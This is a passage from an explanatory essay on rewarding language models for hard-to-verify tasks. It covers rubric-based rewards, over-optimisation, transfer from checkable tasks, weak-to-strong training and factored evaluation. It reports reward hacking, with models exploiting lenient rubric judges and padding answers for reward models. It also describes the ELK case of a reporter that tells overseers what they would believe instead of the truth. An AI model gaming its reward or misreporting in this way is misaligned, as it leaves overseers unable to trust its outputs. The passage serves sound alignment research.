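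| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Plain ratings from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the rewards in training and also graded the answers in the main test, so some of the gain on that test may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini rewards. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, is smaller, at up to 7%, but more convincing because answers are checked against a key.

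The table also shows that rubrics depend on examples. A model wrote better rubrics when it was given a good answer, and a single generic rubric for every question did poorly. A rubric for the surgery question could require an answer to mention complications and ask about the patient's job, but someone has to know to include these requirements. When some questions have answer keys, developers can combine scores from the keys with scores from rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which using verifiable rewards for closed questions and rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

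### Scores from a ranking

A judge may find it easier to say which of two stories is better than to score either one out of ten. *ArenaRL* (2026) therefore ranks several attempts at the same task. With N attempts, ranked from 0 for the best, each gets a reward of 1 − rank ÷ (N − 1), so five attempts get 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The best of five poor attempts gets the same reward as the best of five excellent ones. This keeps a weak model learning, but the rewards alone do not show whether its answers are improving.

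*Tournament Style RL* instead scores every answer against the same small set of reference answers of varying quality, which its developers collect and rank before training. A judge compares each new answer with every reference, and its score is the share of comparisons it wins, so an answer that beats six out of eight scores 0.75 at any point in training. Because each score combines several comparisons, one mistake by the judge matters less. The method beat existing ones on four subjective tasks, and people also preferred its answers in blind comparisons. If a model beat every reference, its score could rise no further, and the developers would need better references.

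A computer can sometimes rank answers without a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026), the model writes programs for optimisation problems whose best solution is unknown, such as finding a short delivery route. A computer runs the programs, checks that each solution is allowed and compares the results, and the best attempt earns an extra reward. This method needs no answer key, but only because the computer can measure each result immediately, which is not possible for the surgery question.

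### When the score rises and quality falls

All of these scores are imperfect, and training hard against an imperfect score can raise it while real quality falls. Gao and colleagues measured this effect, called over-optimisation. Human ratings were too expensive to collect on the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers against a small model and tracked how the large model's score changed.

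The easiest way to optimise is to have a model write n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Gao and colleagues expressed how far this moves the model from its starting point as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take each answer's probability after optimisation, divide it by the probability before, take the log, and average over the answers the optimised system gives. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. For picking the best of n answers it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d as the square root of this divergence, they found that

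true score = d(a − b·d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The a term is the gain from choosing better answers. The b term is the damage from choosing answers that the reward model overrates, and it grows with the square of d. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. By d = 10 it has fallen back to 0, which is where it started, and beyond that the answers are worse than those of the untouched model.

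Those values of a and b are only for illustration. A d of 5 means a divergence of 25, which would require picking the best of about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues developed the formula using up to 1,000 answers. They then tested it on up to 60,000, a divergence of about 10, and it predicted the results well. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, described by a formula with log d in place of the second d. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a reward model.

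Part of the explanation is that picking answers with high scores also picks errors that raise the score. Suppose a reward equals true quality plus random error, and the two vary equally. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better. This effect can slow the gains in quality but not reverse them, so Gao and colleagues concluded that something else must also go wrong. Reward models gave better results when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. A larger answering model did not over-optimise more, but it gained less from optimisation.

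Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. More optimisation helps only until K reaches about log M, and after that the developer needs more data. Extra comparisons help slowly, since going from 1,000 to a million only doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons.

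Both studies used a model to define the truth, and their raters made only random errors at worst. This is a favourable case, in which the judgements are sound but scarce. More comparisons would not correct a bias that the raters shared.

### What happens when models train against rubrics

Models over-optimise for rubrics too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also marked the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Developers don't use the stronger judge for every reward because it costs 20 times as much. Both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22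 points from its peak by step 600.

A stronger judge can also be wrong, and two judges may have different standards. Yang and colleagues therefore put no weight on the size of the gap between the judges' scores. They argue that a fixed difference in strictness would shift one curve up or down but could not make it fall while the other rises. They also tried ignoring a random 30–50% of each rubric's items at every step, so that no single trick would always work. On science questions this improved the late scores by up to 7 points, but they still fell 16 points from their peak.

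Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes of reward hacking. Their team includes Gunjal and other developers of the original method. One cause is a judge that misapplies the rubric. At regular checkpoints, they asked three of the strongest models of the time whether answers deserved the credit they had newly earned on rubric items. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

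The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave credit to answers that met only part of an item, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example, to answers that omitted the required point or its supporting reason, and to answers that were merely on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) tested a similar error by deleting the passage that had earned a credit, and found that the judge could still award the credit.

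The other cause is the rubric. Even with the stronger training judge, the three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions when they were given the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, training made the answers about 1 point more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate and nearly 3 points less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what rubrics leave out. In the rubrics they studied, 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list what a good medical answer should mention but much harder to list every way it could mislead. Their evidence is a correlation, and they ran each kind of training only once. But about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards inclusion, so gains on that test,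 including the 31%, may partly reflect fuller answers rather than better ones.

Developers can reduce the damage by stopping training in time. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how probable those answers would be without it. This probability rose while training was helping and levelled off or fell around when the strong models' scores peaked. Developers can use this check to see when training on a rubric has stopped helping, but not whether the rubric was a good one.

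### Did some tasks only look impossible to score?

A task that nobody could score a few years ago may have a usable reward now, because the earlier attempts may simply have been too poor to score. Reinforcement learning usually compares each answer with others to the same question, so if every attempt scores 0, training has no difference to reinforce. Suppose a model has to reproduce a published experiment, and a checker has a list of ten requirements. If an early model's attempts meet none of them, the list looks useless. Once some attempts meet three and others five, the same list can guide training, and it can show steady progress long before any attempt succeeds.

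The argument is right about many long technical tasks, and it is a good reason to measure partial success. But it depends on a judge being able to see how better attempts differ from worse ones. An experiment fits this condition because each requirement has a definite meaning, even when nobody has met it. On the surgery question, however, language models already write fluent advice that mentions the main risks, so a checklist does little to separate good answers from bad.

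A rubric can become less useful during training in the same way. In Yang's medical experiment, the model earned 98% of the reward on its training questions late in the training run, while the stronger judge gave it about 28% on the separate test. Almost every training answer passed, so the rubric scores barely differed between answers. Developers can write new rubric items as the model changes, and *MetaRubric* does this automatically, but whoever writes them must be able to see what is still wrong with the answers.

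For the poverty question, a rubric could require a forecast to compare similar past policies and state its assumptions and uncertainty. These requirements are sensible, but a developer could learn whether forecasts that meet them are more accurate only by checking shorter forecasts whose outcomes are already known. The developer would then have to assume that the result also holds over forty years.

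## Does training on checkable questions improve answers to the others?

Developers can train a model on mathematics and code for as long as they can pay for the computing, because a program checks every answer. If the skill the model gains spreads to surgery, poverty and ethics, developers may not need a good way to score answers on those subjects. Researchers call this kind of spread "transfer" or "generalisation".

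The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026). Amodei was most confident about tasks with checkable results, such as coding. His one basic doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that AI would manage them, because "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He expects that if he is wrong, models will do all the checkable tasks but only some of the others.

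Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better as developers extend it from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks, because pretraining generalised better when its data broadened. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of mostly literary text, and it did not generalise well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the web and could do things nobody had trained it to do, such as sensibly continuing a list of house sizes and prices. But web text covers nearly every subject, including surgery and ethics, whereas adding scored tasks broadens the training only to tasks that somebody can score.

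In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked where else developers can grade answers automatically, and how far better performance in the graded areas will spill over into the rest. She pointed out that a question can have a definite answer and still be hard to verify. For example, finding out whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance takes a laboratory. A poem that must follow strict rules has no single right answer, but a reader can quickly check whether it follows them.

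Toner also suggested how transfer might work. Models trained on maths and code seem to learn to break a problem into smaller parts, notice mistakes and try again. Those habits should help with almost any subject. She added that researchers cannot predict how far a model's success on one task will carry over to another.

### An experiment that separates the questions from the reward

A model trained on maths and one trained on conversation differ in both the questions they practised on and the way they were rewarded, so comparing them usually reveals little about transfer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varied the questions and the rewards separately. Every run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and used 5,000 prompts and the same training procedure.

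The prompts came from maths competitions, a collection of web questions (mostly about science and technology), or open-ended conversations. Some runs rewarded responses that matched an answer key. Others used a reward model that was trained on human preferences and had no access to the correct answers.

Yin and colleagues then tested every model on both kinds of task. MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, have automatic checks. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard contain open-ended requests, and another language model compares each answer with a reference model's answer. The score reflects how often it prefers the tested model's answer. The AlpacaEval score also corrects for answer length.

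| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer key | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half maths, half conversation | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
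| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The choice of training made little difference on the checkable tests. The model trained on conversation scored 79.2% on MATH500, three problems behind the model trained on maths. The maths-trained model also improved at programming, although its training included almost none. It scored slightly higher than the conversation-trained model on the hardest competition problems, 14.3% against 11.7%.

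The choice of training mattered a great deal on the open-ended tests. Maths training with an answer key raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, while conversation training raised it to 61.2. The gain from maths training is real transfer, although part of it may come from learning to give an orderly answer at all. An earlier model, trained with an answer key on 46 times as many web questions, still scored only 30.3.

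The study supports Amodei's claim that training on checkable questions helps elsewhere, but the help levelled off early. Models improved most on open-ended requests when they trained on such requests with rewards based on human preferences. This fits the reply to Amodei from Bowkis and colleagues, who attribute models' skill at writing to training on similar tasks with feedback from people or models, not to transfer from maths. On tasks that are hard to supervise, that feedback would be unreliable, and Yin's results give little reason to expect maths training to make up for it.

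The open-ended scores also measure the judge model's preferences, and nobody checked whether the preferred answers were true. The reward model was trained on human preferences, and the judge is a chatbot that was probably trained partly on such preferences too, so part of the gain may come from preferences they share. When Yin and colleagues replaced the judge with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the models ranked in the same order, but the conversation-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and the maths-trained model's fell from 29.9 to 8.9. Wen's evaluators had approved more of a model's answers after training even though the answers were hardly any better. A model's AlpacaEval score could therefore rise from 30 to 60 without any improvement in its advice to a patient about LASIK.

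Reinforcement learning may have brought out skills the model already had. Training on only 1,000 conversation prompts raised MATH500 from 71.6 to 76.4, nearly two-thirds of the gain from 5,000, and raised HumanEval by as much as the full set did. The model is unlikely to have learned much new mathematics from 1,000 conversations, but it had read plenty in pretraining, and a little practice at giving good answers may have been enough for it to use what it had read. If so, transfer should work best where the pretraining text already contains the answer, which is doubtful for a question about poverty in 2060.

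*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Tencent, reports less encouraging results from conversation training. Models trained only on open-ended prompts rarely learned to reason step by step. Instead, they wrote longer and longer answers, which the reward model scored more highly. The team mixed in maths and science questions with known answers, and reduced the reward when an answer was much longer than the reasoning before it. Yin's runs lasted 60 rounds of training, while Zeng's lasted up to about 700 steps, so Yin's models may have had less time to exploit the reward model.

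### Answers that a program marks badly

In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems and tested them on two sets of problems with "hard-to-verify" answers. The answers to these problems are known, and are hard to verify only because a simple program may not recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as a list in a different order. For the tests, GPT-4o compared each answer with the known one.

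Tao and colleagues first measured how well automatic judges handle such answers. The best rule-based program never accepted a wrong answer but recognised only 68% of the correct ones. A reward model with a low pass mark recognised 92% of the correct answers but also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

Their method, HERO, combines the two. The program sorts the answers into right and wrong, and the reward model ranks them within each group. With a range of 0.05, for example, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. A persuasive answer that failed the check therefore can't outscore one that passed. The table gives the average scores on the two "hard-to-verify" tests.

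| Reward | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on awkwardly formatted problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| Reward model only | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| Rule-based program only | 57.1 | 54.2 |
| HERO | 66.3 | 56.5 |

Training on easily checked problems improved answers to hard-to-check problems more than training on the hard-to-check problems themselves did. A reliable reward on slightly different problems apparently helped more than an unreliable reward on the right ones. This is encouraging, but it did not hold for OctoThinker, the second model Tao and colleagues tried. With HERO, that model did slightly better after training on the hard-to-check problems (34.6 against 32.6). The two kinds of problem were also similar, differing mainly in how an answer looks on the page, whereas the surgery question differs from a maths problem in much more than format.

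### Easy questions, weak teachers

In 2023 and 2024, researchers tested transfer over a larger distance by treating hard questions as if nobody could answer them. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. One test went from high-school to college science, and another from maths problems with two or three steps to problems with six to eleven. They compared the results with the models' scores on the hard questions without any training and after training on hard questions with correct answers. Training on easy questions usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard ones did.

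Hase and colleagues suspect that training on easy questions draws out knowledge the model already has, in much the same way whatever the difficulty. They also found that easy questions can be the better choice for training, because they cost less and people label them more accurately. Even people who hold or are studying for a PhD can get up to 40% of very specialised physics problems wrong. The advantage of easy questions may start to fade when the gap between easy and hard is large enough.

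Weak-to-strong training keeps the difficulty of the questions the same but uses a weaker teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 to imitate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), they trained a model at about the level of GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, mistakes included. The stronger model ended up considerably better than its teacher.

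Burns and colleagues measured this with the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score here is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student gets 72% after training on the teacher's labels but would get 80% after training on correct ones. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 available points, or 60% of the gap.

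A high figure may partly reflect what the student could do before training. If the student would have scored 70% with no training, the teacher's labels added only 2 of the 10 points that correct labels would have added, or 20%. Hase and colleagues therefore use the untrained student's score as their baseline.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a follow-up, used a small model that averaged 52.6% on five multiple-choice tests to teach a much larger one. The larger model scored 79.4% before training, 86.0% after training on the small model's labels, and 87.0% after training on correct answers. Burns's measure counts the gap from the small model's 52.6% to 87.0%. By that measure the larger model had recovered 97% of the gap after training on the small model's labels, but it had already recovered 78% before training. Measured from its own starting score of 79.4% instead,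 the recovery was 87%.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then tried to remove the teacher's mistakes by training a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal numbers, whether each of its labels was correct. They kept only the labels that seemed most reliable. The student trained on these labels reached 87.1%, as high as one trained on the answer key. The method also came close to training on the answer key in competition maths, where the teacher solved fewer than 5% of the problems. But the small network has to be trained on questions with known answers, and it did worse when the researchers moved it between formats, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A network trained on medical exam questions may therefore be worse at choosing labels for a different kind of task, such as advising a patient about LASIK.

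A student can outperform the teacher whose answers it copies, partly because it uses those answers mainly to identify the task and then draws on knowledge the teacher lacks. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops a mathematical version of this idea, in which the student learns the target task from relatively few examples while keeping what it knew about other tasks. In that analysis, the teacher's errors still limit how accurately the student can learn the target task. The paper also notes that Burns and colleagues had to stop training early, because a student that trains for too long starts to copy its teacher's mistakes.

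### Transfer that nobody can measure

In most of these experiments, the researchers know the transfer worked because they had an answer key for the hard questions, which they kept from the model. Yin's open-ended tests, like hard-to-check questions, had no key, so they could show only that a judge preferred the trained model's answers.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between a true task, which the developer wants the model to do, and a training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. Their example of a true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is honest. A proxy might be predicting the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts these results well may have learned a lot about what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests measure honesty poorly, the model may only have learned to predict poor measures. The developer cannot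 score the true task to find out which happened, since the lack of such a score is why a proxy was needed.

A developer could train a model on medical exam questions and then ask it whether a particular patient should have LASIK. The model's exam results would show that it has learned the facts in the exam, but not whether it weighs those facts well for this patient.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, describes how a model can correctly answer every question people can check and still fail on the others. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the security cameras will show. To predict well, it has to keep track of what happens in the vault, so information about the diamond is somewhere in its internal numbers. The developers want to train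 another part, the reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?" They watch the camera footage, answer the question themselves, and reward the reporter for agreeing with them.

Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One finds the information about the diamond and reports it truthfully. The other works out what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

| What happens | Truthful reporter | Reporter that predicts human belief | Person watching the footage |
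|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera | No | Yes | Yes |

If the training contains only the first two kinds of case, the reporters get identical scores, and adding more of those cases will never distinguish them. If cases of the third kind are included by accident and the developers are fooled, the training penalises the truthful reporter for its correct answers. Evans and colleagues encountered a similar effect when they trained models to predict people's judgements.

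The reporter in the example need not be malicious, because predicting what people believe is another way to score well. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has had a lot of practice at this. Its advice about surgery might match a careful doctor's, including the mistakes that doctors share.

### Can a developer show that the proxy works?

One reply is that transfer has worked whenever researchers have measured it, from maths to code, from high school to college and from weak teachers to strong students. That is some reason to expect it to work elsewhere. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* largely agrees with Amodei, but notes that results tend to be weaker outside the kinds of task a model trained on. However, most of these tests cannot distinguish between the two reporters. Human experts wrote the answers to Hase's college questions, so a model that predicted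 what an expert would say would have earned full marks.

Weak-to-strong experiments are the best evidence that training on flawed judgements can bring out answers more accurate than those judgements, because a student that beats its teacher cannot merely be predicting what the teacher would say. But training had to stop early, since longer training pushed the student towards the teacher's errors. A developer without an answer key would have to guess when to stop.

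Patel also pointed out in the interview that people become good even at things that don't give them clear feedback, so a system that learned as people do would not need a checkable reward for everything. People do transfer skills, and a surgeon's training helps with unusual patients. But the comparison with people raises the same difficulty, because we know that someone is good at an unverified task only if we have some other way to judge the results. Kahneman and Klein gave reasons to doubt experts' intuition where feedback is missing.

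Truthful reporting may be easier to learn. The vault system already tracks the diamond, so reading off its location might take less work than also simulating a person, and developers could favour simpler or faster reporters. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complexity and slowness, and described situations in which each penalty would fail. For example, if the system represents the vault very differently from the way we do, translating that into an answer about the diamond could be complicated, while the system might already have a model of human beliefs that is easy to use. They wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so their examples show that favouring simplicity isn't guaranteed to work. How often it would fail in practice is an open question.

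A more practical approach is to train and test on cases where people were wrong and later found out. Suppose a hospital has records of patients whom surgeons considered good candidates for LASIK but who had serious complications. A model that predicts the surgeons' opinions would get these cases wrong, while one that predicts outcomes would do better. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two similar tests, one using questions that experts can answer but the model's supervisors cannot, and the other using finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends.

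Tests like these can rule out a model that only repeats its supervisors' beliefs, and they are well suited to medicine, where many outcomes eventually become known. They are less useful for the poverty question, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy. They are least useful for the question about eating animals, because no later discovery has settled it, so there is no record of people being wrong. A developer could test a model on past moral views that most people now reject, such as the defence of slavery, but the model could pass by predicting what people believe today.

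Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to justify a proxy where no such cases exist. Researchers could learn enough about how generalisation works to predict it without scoring the true task. Theories such as those of weak-to-strong training are a start, but they describe simplified models and cannot yet predict whether a chatbot trained on maths will give sound advice about a policy's effects in 2060. Researchers could also make people better at judging the true task. Even a slow and expensive method would help, because a developer could use it on a small sample of answers to find out whether the proxy had worked.

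## Can a hard judgement be split into easy ones?

A patient who cannot tell good advice about LASIK from bad may still be able to judge smaller pieces of it. Ought based years of research on that possibility, starting from what it called the delegation problem. Suppose some experts could answer your question, but they care only about the score you give them. For a surgeon the score might be a fee, and for a model it is the reward in training. The delegation problem is how to set the scores so that these experts help you as much as experts who cared about you would, when you can't tell whether their work is good.

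Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, assumed as little as possible about the experts' motives, so that a solution would work for people and machines alike. He thought a working system would eventually have to assume more.

### Splitting the surgery question

Ought proposed factored evaluation. A judge who can't say which of two answers is better asks easier subquestions, and splits those again until each is simple enough to settle directly.

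To choose between the two opinions on LASIK, the judge asks three subquestions:

1. What factors should I consider?
2. How do surgery and glasses compare on those factors?
3. Given those comparisons, what should I do?

Two experts also answer each of these sub-questions. On the first, one expert might list appearance and effectiveness, and the other fraud and mutations. The judge may not know which list is better, so they go down another level and ask which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts discuss, and which factors the most recent clinical trial mentions. Anyone can answer these questions by reading a few pages. The judge rewards the experts who summarised the pages accurately, uses their summaries to choose between the two lists of factors, and works back up to the original question.

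Each choice produces a reward, so an expert who wants a high score has a reason to answer well at every level. This works only if the judges choose correctly at the bottom and combine the results correctly on the way up. The second condition is easy to overlook. Ten Reddit posts show what people on Reddit talk about, but they may all leave out a rare complication, so a judge could reward a perfect summary of them and still end up with a poor list of factors.

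### From better judgements to a better model

Factored evaluation is closely related to iterated amplification, a training method that Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes this method as building a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions.

The method repeats two steps. First, a person splits a question into parts and asks a model for help with them, which should produce a better answer than either could give alone. Then developers train the model to give that better answer without splitting the question, which they call distillation. The person can then use the stronger model on the parts of a harder question. Ought regarded factored evaluation as effectively the same method, with reinforcement learning as the distillation step.

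For example, a model that can only summarise clinical trials might help a patient work out which complications matter. After training on the patient's conclusions, the model could list those complications itself, and the patient could then compare surgery with glasses. But if the patient misses a mistake in the first round, the model learns that mistake and carries it into the second. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) points out that the method also relies on people to split complex tasks safely, which gets harder as the tasks become more complex.

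### Judging articles they had not read

Language models were too weak to test this idea in 2018, so Ought used people. In its first experiments, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 people each. Participants mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by splitting them into parts. Ought called the sessions exploratory and did not treat them as evidence for or against the idea.

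It then switched from producing answers in pieces to judging them in pieces. Experts could already produce good answers, and building even a moderately complex answer from small parts took an enormous number of steps.

In one example, the experts read a Wikipedia article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. The judge, who had not read it, had to decide whether the plan could have worked. Ought had told one expert to be accurate and the other to trick the judge. One expert answered that the plan had fundamental problems, and the other that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it.

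Stuhlmüller followed one line of questions to its end. The judge asked for the best argument for one answer over the other, and then asked how strong it was. The argument was that the television programme *MythBusters* had shown that a pykrete boat was possible. A later subquestion was whether the programme's makers doubted that it would work at scale. One expert quoted a line about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other quoted a line about the makers having built a small boat but doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. A judge who knew nothing about the project could see which quotation answered the question.

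In another version of the game, about album reviews, Ought enforced a strict gap between judge and experts. Judges could read at most 650 characters and ask at most six questions, and each question went to a new judge under the same limits. The experts could not misquote the review. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), several months of testing had not shown the method to be reliable. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people played, but many depended on the rules of the game or the style of album reviews. One question led to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and after more than two months nobody had reached an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore.

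Ought (2020) tested a simpler arrangement. A staff member read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and argued for the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims that each had their own quotations. A second person added opposing quotations. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. (In debate, a related method, the judge usually reads the entire exchange.) Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely to be valid.

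| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Splitting caught most false claims, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. The evidence is weak, because Ought chose the cut-off for "likely" after seeing the data, and other settings brought the share of correct verdicts down to 55%. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that the extra level helped. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited short arguments.

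### Checking the process instead of the result

Ought's next idea was to have people supervise the steps that lead to an answer, so nobody would have to score the answer itself. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

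The same essay sketches a process for deciding whether to take iron supplements. You clarify what benefit you want, search for studies, and check whether each one had participants like you, was a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has an acceptable risk of bias. You discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. A developer can train a model on each step without waiting to see whether anyone's health improves. Ought expected this approach to work even for forecasts over decades, where nobody can collect outcomes in time, and to leave the model no outcome measure to exploit.

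Ought doubted that developers would choose to build systems from separate steps. Developers can almost always raise a particular score by training the whole system to improve it, and the steps then soon stop being meaningful on their own. Image recognition and language processing had both moved from structured systems to this kind of training.

Ought built Elicit, a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature, around supervising the steps of a task. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developers improved Elicit. They split a task, compared the results with correct answers, found the step that had failed, and split or changed that step. On questions held back for testing, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% for assessing whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from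 38% to 69% for questions about papers on language processing.

These are large gains on useful work, but the developers always had the correct answers and needed them to find out which step had failed. A developer who split the surgery question badly would have no similar way to notice.

### How small errors add up

Splitting a judgement also creates more chances for error. Suppose a verdict depends on 20 smaller judgements, all of which must be right, and each judge is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole verdict is right is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

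Voting can repair much of this. If three judges decide each part by majority and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is 99.3% when p is 95%. The chance that all 20 parts are right rises to about 86%. But the calculation assumes that the judges make different mistakes. Suppose instead that half of each judge's errors come from parts that fool everybody.

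| Judges voting on each part | Whole verdict right, all errors independent | Whole verdict right, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 58% |
| Any larger number | Approaches 100% | Never above about 60% |

The judges in Ought's film experiment shared at least one bias, a tendency to believe claims whether or not they were true. Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

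*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote often missed it because the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison slightly favours the single model, since identifying the best model requires an answer key.

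A common formula treats N judges as equivalent to N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) derives it from the variance of the vote. With a correlation of 0.5, three judges are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and a hundred to about 2. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) similarly finds that even a very large committee keeps making some errors when its members tend to be wrong on the same cases.

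Where the errors are close to independent, however, splitting and voting can work extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves, and earlier attempts by language models had broken down within a few hundred. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a model, and repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

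1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the model gets each move right 99% of the time, accepting a move once it leads by three votes gives only about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that chance to 99%. The system completed more than a million steps with no errors.

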